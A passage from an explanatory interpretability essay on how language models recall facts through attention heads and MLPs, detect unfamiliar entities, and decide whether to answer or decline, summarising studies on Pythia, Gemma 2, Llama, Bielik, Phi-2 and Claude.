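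In the invented example, suppose the prompt becomes "The Colosseum is in the city of". The subject head still adds 3 for Rome and 2 for Italy. A relation head for cities adds 2 for Rome and 2 for Paris, so Rome has the highest total, 5. The subject head helps with both questions, even though its output doesn't depend on which one is asked.

Subject heads specialise in kinds of attribute, sometimes very narrowly. To see what each head extracts, the researchers applied its value and output matrices directly to a subject's enriched vector. A head in layer 17 produced "USA" for Michael Jordan, "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "England" for Stephen Hawking. A head in layer 22 produced "basketball" and "NBA" for Jordan, but nothing with much confidence for the footballer David Beckham.

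### What would separate one request from many contributions?

Some of the evidence from Geva and colleagues fits both accounts. Their extraction events depend on the attention update of a whole layer, which is the sum of all its heads' outputs, so "Apple" could rank first in the sum without ranking first in any one head's output. Blocking the relation words made these events rarer, which could mean either that the heads lacked information about which attribute to extract or that the relation heads had lost their input.

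A better test is to keep the subject, change the relation and watch the same head. The causal mask makes the vectors at "Michael Jordan" identical in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The head's value and output matrices are also the same, so the relation can only affect how strongly the head attends to each subject token. If the query at the final position selects exactly one attribute, it must do so by increasing attention to the subject in the heads that extract that attribute and reducing it in the others.

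*Summing Up the Facts* reports only a handful of subject heads that behave this way, all for attributes related to countries. The layer-17 head, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. Other subject heads attended strongly to Michael Jordan whatever the question, or varied without a clear pattern. So requests of the kind Geva and colleagues proposed do exist in Pythia 2.8B, but they seem to contribute little to the selection on these prompts. The researchers began the project hoping to find many heads that combine differently for each request, but did not find enough relation-dependent attention to support that idea.

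The prompts are a narrow sample, though. Most concern sports, countries, cities and other categories with common one-word answers, where promoting the whole category helps. A relation head that promotes "companies" has far more candidates to cover, and it is less obvious that a sum of this kind could yield the correct owner of an obscure firm.

Model size also matters. In Pythia 6.9B, relation heads often favoured the right attribute while reading only the relation words. One head in layer 26 promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Blocking the relation words from attending to the subject made the head promote the same set of sports for every player. Information about the athlete had apparently moved to the word "sport" before the head read it there. Splitting a head's output by token therefore shows which position the head read from, which may not be where the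 information originated.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied a similar split to four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They blanked out two entities in a sentence, asked the model to fill them in, and recorded what each head contributed just before the second entity. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of five relations was involved, using five examples of each. The classifier was right about 90% of the time when it used the heads' separate contributions, compared with 75% to 87% when it used the undivided attention state. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they kept only what each head had read from the subject's last token.

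Most information about the relation thus seems to come from tokens other than the subject's last one, as we would expect if the model uses relation heads. The 65% is harder to interpret because the type of subject can help predict the relation. If the subject is a star, for example, "constellation" is a better guess than "child". So although random guessing would get only 20%, the difference may not show that heads read the subject differently depending on the relation.

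The classifier did much better on some relations than on others. With all 16 relations as options, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 99% on "constellation" and 40% on "part of". Its predictions were more precise for relations whose signal was concentrated in a few heads. Popovič and Färber say their scores for heads and tokens explain the classifier's decisions, but the language model itself may not use the same signals.

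### Does a head's name describe the head?

Names such as "subject head" are based on how heads behave on a small set of prompts, and the same head may do something else in other text. *Summing Up the Facts* checked this by running the model on 10,000 CounterFact prompts. A subject head that extracts sports also gave high scores to "beer", "gun" and "stock", and the paper summarised its range as hedonism, wealth, sport and violence. One of the more important mixed heads for the sport and country prompts seemed to specialise in transport and consumable goods. It may have contributed to the sport prompts because "Golf" is both a sport and a car.

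Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied this problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from 2024. HeadVis is Anthropic's tool for browsing the passages where a head is most active in a broad collection of text. It also estimates which learned features make the head attend to a token and which features the head writes. Earlier work had found that one of the heads they examined measures the width of a line of text. In the broader collection, this head also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". In a test prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, so even "connects the parts of a year" was too simple a description.

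A different head had become known for selecting the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, whether that is an answer option or a speaker in a dialogue. Selecting the correct option is one instance of this more general behaviour. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single behaviour, but say they aren't fully convinced.

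Luger and colleagues understood a third head only in part. They gave the model 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, although one was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. A list of attended words would not have explained this behavior, because the head was responding to information stored at "a" rather than to the word itself.

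Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. In the additive account, "subject head" should therefore mean only "a head that reads mostly from the subject on these prompts". This doesn't undermine the finding that the heads' contributions add up, because that finding is about the same prompts. Others can now run the same kind of check on open models, using the HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models that Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

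Direct logit attribution can also miss what a head writes for later layers to use. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by looking for other inputs that give the head nearly the same output. Suppose a head's output for "Beats Music is owned by" is almost the same as for "iTunes is owned by" but very different from its output for "YouTube is owned by". The output then encodes something the first two inputs share, such as a link to Apple, but not the product's name.

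To find such inputs, Huang and colleagues train a second network that takes an internal vector and generates texts likely to produce it. They run those texts through the original model and measure how close the resulting vectors are to the original. They tested the method on 26 heads in a small GPT-2 that earlier researchers had labeled while studying how the model completes a sentence with the right person's name, and it supported the earlier interpretation for 23 of them. Labels from a narrow task can evidently be reliable for that task, even if they don't carry over to other text. On factual recall, Huang and colleagues offer only preliminary results from upper-layer heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, whose outputs sometimes encoded general knowledge about the subject.

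### Could an MLP do the selecting?

Both accounts of extraction give attention heads a large part in choosing the attribute. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a transformer could leave the choice to an MLP. They consider a model with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where every combination has one attribute, and show that a single layer can answer every question if each token's vector has

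$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

entries. The length grows in proportion to the number of relations but only slowly with the number of subjects.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, a subject's vector consists of $R$ blocks, each with a code for one attribute. Beats Music would have one block for its owner, another for its founder and so on. The MLP receives the subject's vector together with the relation, which pushes the entries of every block except the requested one far below zero. The MLP's nonlinear function turns negative numbers into zero, so only the requested block remains. They also prove that a version without an MLP works, in which $R$ attention heads select the block and the vectors are slightly longer. A model of either kind would answer every question correctly, so we can't tell from its answers which kind it is.

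Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training finds such a solution. They fixed the attention weights at uniform values, so attention could not select anything. With up to 16 relations, the models memorised every fact once the vectors had at least 128 entries. The researchers then froze a trained model, made up new random facts and rewrote only the subjects' vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about these facts, which it had never seen, so it must have learned a general way of selecting the answer.

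They also made the vectors too short, with 24 to 48 entries for 16 relations. Between 78% and 84% of the resulting errors gave a true attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model named the founder of Beats Music when asked for its owner. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. A misfiring subject head pushes toward the same kind of error, so we couldn't tell from this error whether attention or an MLP had failed.

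These are one-layer models of arbitrary facts. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear function can often read attributes from the subject's vector in five pretrained language models. This fits their theory but doesn't show what selects the attribute. The results from Pythia give some evidence against an MLP selector at the final position, because the MLPs there promote many countries without favouring the right one. But *Summing Up the Facts* mainly measured the MLPs' direct effect on the scores. For some relations, the MLPs also had indirect effects that depended on the subject, which the researchers left unexplained.

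### Several routes to the same fact

Enrichment also involves many parts. Hochman and colleagues found redundancy in the layers that process the subject, where either of two routes would be enough. This differs from an additive mechanism, in which different contributions add up to the answer.

In one experiment, models completed prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" while most layers received the vectors for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Only a few chosen layers processed Merkel's vector, each passing its result to the next chosen layer. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other layers to process Merkel. The search for these paths through the layers started at the word embeddings and jumped as far ahead as it could each time without losing the answer. About 33% of the paths found in Llama 3.1 8B, and 79% in Qwen3 8B, skipped at least one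 layer.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the layer where the model normally has what it needs. The search found a different path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended later, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen, compared with about 5 and 8 for the main paths. For roughly a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative and the model still gave the right answer.

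The search takes the longest jump at each step and doesn't try every combination, so it probably misses many other paths. But Hochman and colleagues can't say whether a model uses its alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. The paths may be leftovers from training. The layer where they end also depends partly on how the experiment is done. When the researchers left out Gates's vectors and held Merkel's vector constant through the skipped layers, the paths in Llama ended near layer 18 instead of 14.

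## What does the model find when the subject is unfamiliar?

The experiments on recall mostly used subjects that the model knows. Suppose a model is instead asked "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", where Wilson Brown is an invented player. The three-step account predicts that early attention heads will copy "Wilson" onto "Brown", as they would for any two-word name. The MLPs should then add little to the vector at "Brown", because training stored no facts for that combination of words. When heads at the final position attend to "Brown", they should therefore have little to extract.

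No step in this sequence stops the model from answering when the attention heads retrieve little about the subject. Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities, so some continuation always ranks highest.

### What an invented name adds

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared real and invented subjects in Phi-2, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. The logit lens is hard to use here, because a middle-layer vector often gives its highest scores to common words such as "not" and "more", whatever the prompt is about. Tuomi therefore runs two matched prompts, subtracts one final-position vector from the other, and applies the lens to the difference:

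$$\Delta\text{logits} = (h_{\text{real}} - h_{\text{invented}})\,W_U^{\top}$$

Here $h_{\text{real}}$ and $h_{\text{invented}}$ are the vectors from the same layer in the two runs, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into token scores. Whatever the prompts share cancels out, so tokens that the real name promotes get high scores and tokens that the invented name promotes get very negative ones.

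In one pair, the prompts were "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the". Phi-2 continued with "Tesla coil" for Tesla and "first practical electric motor" for Vogelkirche. In another pair, the model had Marie Curie discovering polonium and radium, and the invented Helena Brandström discovering a new species of moth. The answers are about equally specific, but the differences at layer 28 are not alike:

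| Pair | Tokens favoured by the real name | Tokens favoured by the invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Vogelkirche | Tesla, alternating, electric | Vog, von |
| Curie, Brandström | radio, Radiation, radioactive | Brand |

The model retrieves associations for the real names (Tesla worked on alternating current), but only pieces of the name itself for the invented ones. The result was the same when Tuomi compared each name with a neutral prompt about "a person". "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" has seven more tokens than "Nikola Tesla", which shifts the position of everything after it, so Tuomi repeated the comparison with the invented name Halvard Kessler in prompts of equal length. The model still retrieved facts for Tesla, Curie and Newton, while for Kessler it retrieved his own name and some unrelated tokens.

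The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, doesn't always show that a subject is unfamiliar. Tuomi asked Phi-2 for the heights of Mount Cook, which is real, and Mount Silverhorn, which is not, and described both as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps. The model gave 3,724 metres for Cook and about 2,800 for Silverhorn, with almost the same entropy (2.14 and 2.36). But Cook's vector favoured words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn's favoured only round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. With the inventors, entropy did separate the real names from the invented ones.

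We can't estimate a rate from these pairs because Tuomi built them by hand and chose the published cases from several hundred readings. A fact missing from the top tokens may still be present, but too weakly for the lens to show it. And because the readings come from the final position, we can't tell from them whether the vector at "Vogelkirche" never acquired any facts or the heads failed to retrieve them.

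### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the last token of the subject. They collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two Gemma 2 models (with 2 and 9 billion parameters) for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

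They then used sparse autoencoders to split each entity's vector into latents. A latent has the value zero unless its signal passes a learned threshold, so we can ask how often it is active in each group. The separation score of latent $j$ for unknown entities is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of prompts in that group for which the latent is active at the entity's last token. A latent that is active for 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The score for known entities is the same subtraction the other way round.

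A latent could score well on players and badly on songs, so Ferrando and colleagues compared latents by their lowest score across the four types and selected the one whose lowest score was highest. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2B model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off, and the latents that worked across types were in the middle layers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a later audit of the two latents selected in this model, places the known-entity latent in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent in layer 15.

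A small change to a name can switch which latent is active. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The check included Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had found similar latents.

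| Share of new songs that activate the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the latents are far from perfect detectors. In the 2B model, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data.

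The latents might also be responding to predictable words rather than to entities the model recognizes. The words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another, so a latent for predictable words could be mistaken for a latent for known titles. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text by comparing each latent's activity with the probability the model gave the token. In the 2B model, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, and they conclude that predictability can't explain the latents.

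This test is weak evidence about the known-entity latent because the latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation with predictability would be only about 0.08 even if the tokens that activate it were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. So the latent may partly track predictability. The zero correlation for the unknown-entity latent is more reassuring, although Ferrando and colleagues found that the tokens that activate it are somewhat less predictable than average.

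None of this measures how many facts the vector contains. A result cited by Ferrando and colleagues comes closer. Gottesman and Geva (2024) found that a classifier trained on an entity's vectors can estimate how accurately the model will answer questions about that entity. We would expect this if the vectors of poorly known subjects contain fewer facts, but a classifier could also succeed by detecting how famous the entity is.

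### Heads attend less to unfamiliar subjects

To find the route that facts take in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching. They ran one prompt about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, then copied single vectors from the known run into the unknown run. Suppose the model predicts "Lakers" for a known player and "Warriors" for an unknown one. The measure is how much of the known run's preference for "Lakers" comes back:

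$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(\text{Lakers} - \text{Warriors})_{\text{patched run}}}{(\text{Lakers} - \text{Warriors})_{\text{known run}}}$$

The names stand for the two tokens' scores, and a value of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference. For all four entity types and both model sizes, the researchers found much the same route that earlier researchers had found in older models.

The patch transplants facts about the known player, so it shows where facts travel when they are present but not that the unknown player's vector is empty.

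In the 2B model, an attribute-extraction head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and another in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more from the final position to the last token of a known entity than to that of an unknown one.

Known and unknown names differ in many ways that could cause this, such as how common their words are, so Ferrando and colleagues intervened on the latents. When they added the unknown-entity latent's direction to the last token of a known entity, the heads attended to that token less. Adding the known-entity direction to an unknown entity made the heads attend to it more.

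They suggest that the added direction changes the key at the subject, so the key matches the query less well. This could have a large effect on the answer. In the additive account, a head's contribution from the subject is multiplied by the head's attention weight on the subject. If that weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the contribution falls to a third, even if the facts stored at the subject stay the same.

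Almost any large addition to a vector might disturb attention, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, using 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten random latents the selected latent beat by a statistically significant margin.

| | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
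| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity latent in the 9B model, which lowered attention barely more than random latents did. The latent with the next-best separation score passed nine of the ten tests. So the latent that best identifies unknown entities isn't necessarily one that controls attention to them.

For an unfamiliar subject, the model seems to store less information at the name and attend to it less. If the vector at the name contains no facts about the subject, the lower attention does no harm, and it may even help by keeping out stray associations with parts of the name. But the model may have learned a single obscure fact about a subject and still treat the subject as unknown, and low attention could then prevent the heads from retrieving that fact. We can't tell from these experiments how often that happens.

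### Steering toward refusal

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the model says. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Each test had 100 questions about unknown entities. The latents came from the base model, before chat training, but they still affected the chat model's responses.

Adding the unknown-entity direction in the 2B model raised refusals to nearly 100% for players, films, cities and songs. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly. In one example, the model fabricated an answer about Wilson Brown when this direction was added, though it had refused without it. Ten random latents at the same layer and strength served as controls.

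The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the known-entity direction didn't lower refusals at all.

The additions were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to. The paper prints the 2B model's answers at different strengths to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. With no addition, the model said Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 400, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range Ferrando and colleagues used for their main tests, it began to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. At 800, its output began with stray characters and changed his name to Barnhart. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a stronger addition doesn't always produce a clearer refusal.

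In a different intervention, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction, because the intervention doesn't require an oversized addition.

Ferrando and colleagues' experiments still don't connect refusal to attention. In the refusal tests, they steered both the subject and the tokens that end the user's turn. In the attention tests, they steered only the subject and added less of the direction. The direction could affect refusal without changing how much any head attends to the subject.

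Other researchers have had mixed success at steering with directions that separate familiar from unfamiliar names. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one such direction separates fake entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onward but hardly changes the model's behaviour. Steering along it even made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output and outweighs the signal about whether the entity is real. This copying is reminiscent of the name fragments in Phi-2.

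By contrast, Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B both ways along the difference between the average vectors for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering along random directions of the same size only produced broken text.

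Brzezinka added the direction at every token while the model wrote its answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own familiarity signal at the end of the question does. It also covers only one model and 42 athletes in each group.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The labels "known" and "unknown" are rough. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know a subject but miss the attributes they asked about. The rule is also stricter for some types of subject than for others. A player counts as known with two right answers out of three, but films had six attributes, including easy ones such as genre. If a film counts as known because the model got its genre and director right, the model may still never have learned its cast.

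In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). For each name, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the MLP activity was before the model wrote anything.

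This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the strangeness of invented names can't explain the result.

Accuracy was very different. Brzezinka had each model describe each famous athlete five times and counted the athletes for whom all five descriptions were correct.

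| Famous athletes described correctly, out of 42 | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The strict grades are somewhat too harsh, since they count some truncated answers as wrong. Still, the smallest model recognised famous names almost perfectly but made errors in almost every description. Its typical mistake was to identify an athlete correctly and then invent an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

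Recognition didn't lead these models to decline to answer either. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer. Whether a model declines must also depend on other circuits.

To find a signal closer to the requested fact, Ferrando and colleagues searched the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, for latents whose activations differ before right and wrong answers. They read these latents after the question, where information about both the subject and the relation is available. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a police statement that doesn't disclose someone's condition. The test used different models and questions from Brzezinka's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but recognising a name looks much easier than predicting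 whether the answer will be right.

Asking a model how well it knows a subject is not a reliable way to find out. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models on 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They counted a model as recognising an entity only if it stated a correct, specific fact that it couldn't have guessed from the prompt. They also asked models which of two entities they recognised better. The models' answers reflected the entities' fame rather than the models' own knowledge. Each model's ranking agreed fairly well with how many of the 36 models recognised the entity (a correlation of about 0.6), but hardly at all with the model's own performance.

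### A switch or a scale?

Recognition might be all-or-nothing, on for Michael Jordan and off for Wilson Brown, or it might vary by degree. We can't determine which from Ferrando and colleagues' design, because they discarded the entities that a model partly knows, and their separation score counts only whether a latent is active, not how strongly.

Li and Shi's recognition score for an entity is the share of 36 models that passed a yes-or-no test, so a score of 0.12 means that about four models recognised the entity. The scores vary smoothly between 0 and 1, but they could do so even if recognition were all-or-nothing in each model.

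Brzezinka's study of graded familiarity tests this inside individual models. It covers 240 invented Polish entities and 1,200 real ones, which are divided into ten equal bands by Wikipedia page views. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a classifier to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, then checked whether its scores rise with popularity among the real names. The table gives the rank correlation between score and popularity, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

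| Model family | Correlation between familiarity score and popularity |
|---|---|
| Bielik (trained mainly for Polish) | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (further trained on Polish) | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Familiarity seems to be graded in Bielik and PLLuM. It seems more binary in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, whose vectors separate real names from invented ones but hardly reflect popularity.

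Exposure to Polish text appears to raise the correlation. Two of the PLLuM models began as other companies' models, so Brzezinka compared them before and after their Polish training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Size mattered much less, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached only 0.11.

Despite their flat results, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 seem to me more likely to have a scale than a switch. Qwen3-14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even for the most popular Polish entities. If nearly all of these names are obscure to a model, its scores will hardly vary, even if it has a scale that would show up with names it knows better. Gemma-4-12B showed some gradation among the famous athletes, where it tended to refuse questions about the ones its vectors marked as less familiar. A graded signal could still produce an all-or-nothing refusal if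 the model declines to answer whenever the signal falls below some threshold.

The scale reflects popularity as well as knowledge, because Brzezinka trained the classifier to treat popular names as familiar. Part of the signal may also come from spelling. A simple classifier given only the letters of a name separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the classifiers that used the largest model in each family. Still, Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular, and its familiarity scores helped predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for popularity.

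### Why the guess looks plausible

Phi-2 had no facts about Vogelkirche but still named an invention. It also gave a height for Silverhorn, and Gemma 2 gave a city as Barnhorst's birthplace. Relation heads may explain these answers. In the additive account, they promote answers of the right type without any information about the subject, so they should still do so when the subject contributes nothing. This is an inference, because *Summing Up the Facts* tested familiar subjects and not invented ones.

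Suppose a prompt asks which country an invented monument is in. To use made-up numbers, say the relation heads add 2.5 to France's score and 2 each to Italy's and Spain's, and nothing raises Rome's score above zero. If these are the only options, softmax gives France 44%, Italy and Spain 26% each, and Rome 4%. The model will most likely name a country, and if it always picks the top token, that country will be France. A reader can't tell from this answer that the subject contributed nothing to it.

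When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, some extraction events remained, and these fit this explanation. Li and Shi also found that models scored close to zero on invented people and tools but slightly better on invented papers, whose topics can be guessed from their descriptive titles.

An unfamiliar subject may still affect the answer. "Barnhorst" looks German, which could favour Berlin over other cities. The rest of the prompt can help too. A birth year of 1859 makes an electric motor a reasonable guess, and a location in the Southern Alps limits how high a mountain could be. The MLPs at the final position also promote answers of the right type, so relation heads may not be the main reason the model gives such answers.

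To test the explanation, researchers could split each head's output by token on prompts about invented subjects, then remove the relation heads' contribution. If the model still gave answers of the right type, those answers would have to come from another source.

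## Why does a model answer when it could decline?

When attention heads at the final position attend to an unfamiliar name and extract little information, the model can still decline to answer instead of making something up. It will write "I don't know", like any other text, if those tokens score highest. Whether they do depends largely on how its developers trained it.

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to answer users' questions and, often, to decline some of them. Researchers at Anthropic saw Claude 3.5 Haiku both continue text and decline to answer when they tested it with the name Michael Batkin, which it doesn't recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied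 that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

### Base models have to guess

In ordinary text, people almost always write the name of a sport after "plays the sport of", and hardly ever "I don't know". A model that predicts text well will therefore name a sport even when it has no information about the person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that base models will state some falsehoods even if their training text contains none. They compare writing a response with the easier task of judging whether a response is valid. A base model can do the judging too, because it assigns a probability to every response. Suppose each question has $|V|$ valid responses and $|E|$ plausible false ones. We count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and we test this rule on an equal mix of valid and false responses. If the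 rule misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of them, the share of falsehoods in the model's own output is at least

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is about 0.005. If the rule misclassifies 10% of responses about birthdays, the model's rate of stating wrong dates must be at least 19% minus $\delta$.

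The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is how much the total probability of the responses above the threshold differs between the model and the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its $\delta$ would be large if the training text mostly gives dates. Training a model to predict text pushes $\delta$ toward zero, so it also pushes the model away from always declining.

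Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate from the training text alone. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

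The bound does not mean that chat models must make the same errors. They can learn to decline even where their training text would have continued with a date, but post-training has to teach them this.

### Refusal as the default in Claude

Anthropic's researchers split Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity into features, which are learned components much like sparse autoencoder latents, to find out what post-training had added to the model. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activations of later features and the score of the next token.

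In the chat about Michael Batkin, two paths competed to determine the first token of the response. One led from features related to sports to features that promote naming a sport. The other led to "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated the "can't answer" features directly. So did features for unfamiliar names, which received input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names.

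Any chat question about a person supplies most of these inputs, so the "can't answer" features should be active unless something inhibits them. The researchers tested this by asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features related to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

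In this account, Claude declines by default, and recognizing an entity removes the refusal. This agrees with what Ferrando and colleagues found when they steered Gemma 2 with latents for known and unknown entities.

The researchers then turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model stopped declining and named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

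Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions that succeeded needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs don't show why a head attends where it does, so we can't tell from them whether lower attention to unfamiliar names contributes to the refusal.

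### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A model that declines by default can still give false answers if something other than knowing the answer turns off the refusal. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

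None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, although less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. This suggests that Claude recognised Karpathy's name, and that recognising it was enough to turn off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

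Brzezinka measured the same gap between recognition and knowledge in the Bielik models, but here the researchers could trace how it led to a false answer. This is only one example, though, and they don't report how many of Claude's false answers arise this way. Recognition also can't explain a model's errors about people whose names it treats as unfamiliar.

### Do other models decline by default?

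In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared three small chat models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts from before the models' training data ended, 153 about obscure facts from before that date, and 488 about later events. Kazei uses "confabulation" to mean a confident wrong answer.

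All three models answered 30% to 32% of the questions correctly, but they declined at very different rates. Llama declined 97.5% of the later questions that it didn't get right, Qwen declined 37% of the ones it didn't get right, and Gemma was in between. How much a model knows therefore doesn't determine how often it declines.

Qwen's refusals also had little to do with uncertainty about the particular fact. It declined 147 times, always on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On questions about obscure earlier facts, it gave 102 wrong answers and never declined. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor (Rod Steiger won).

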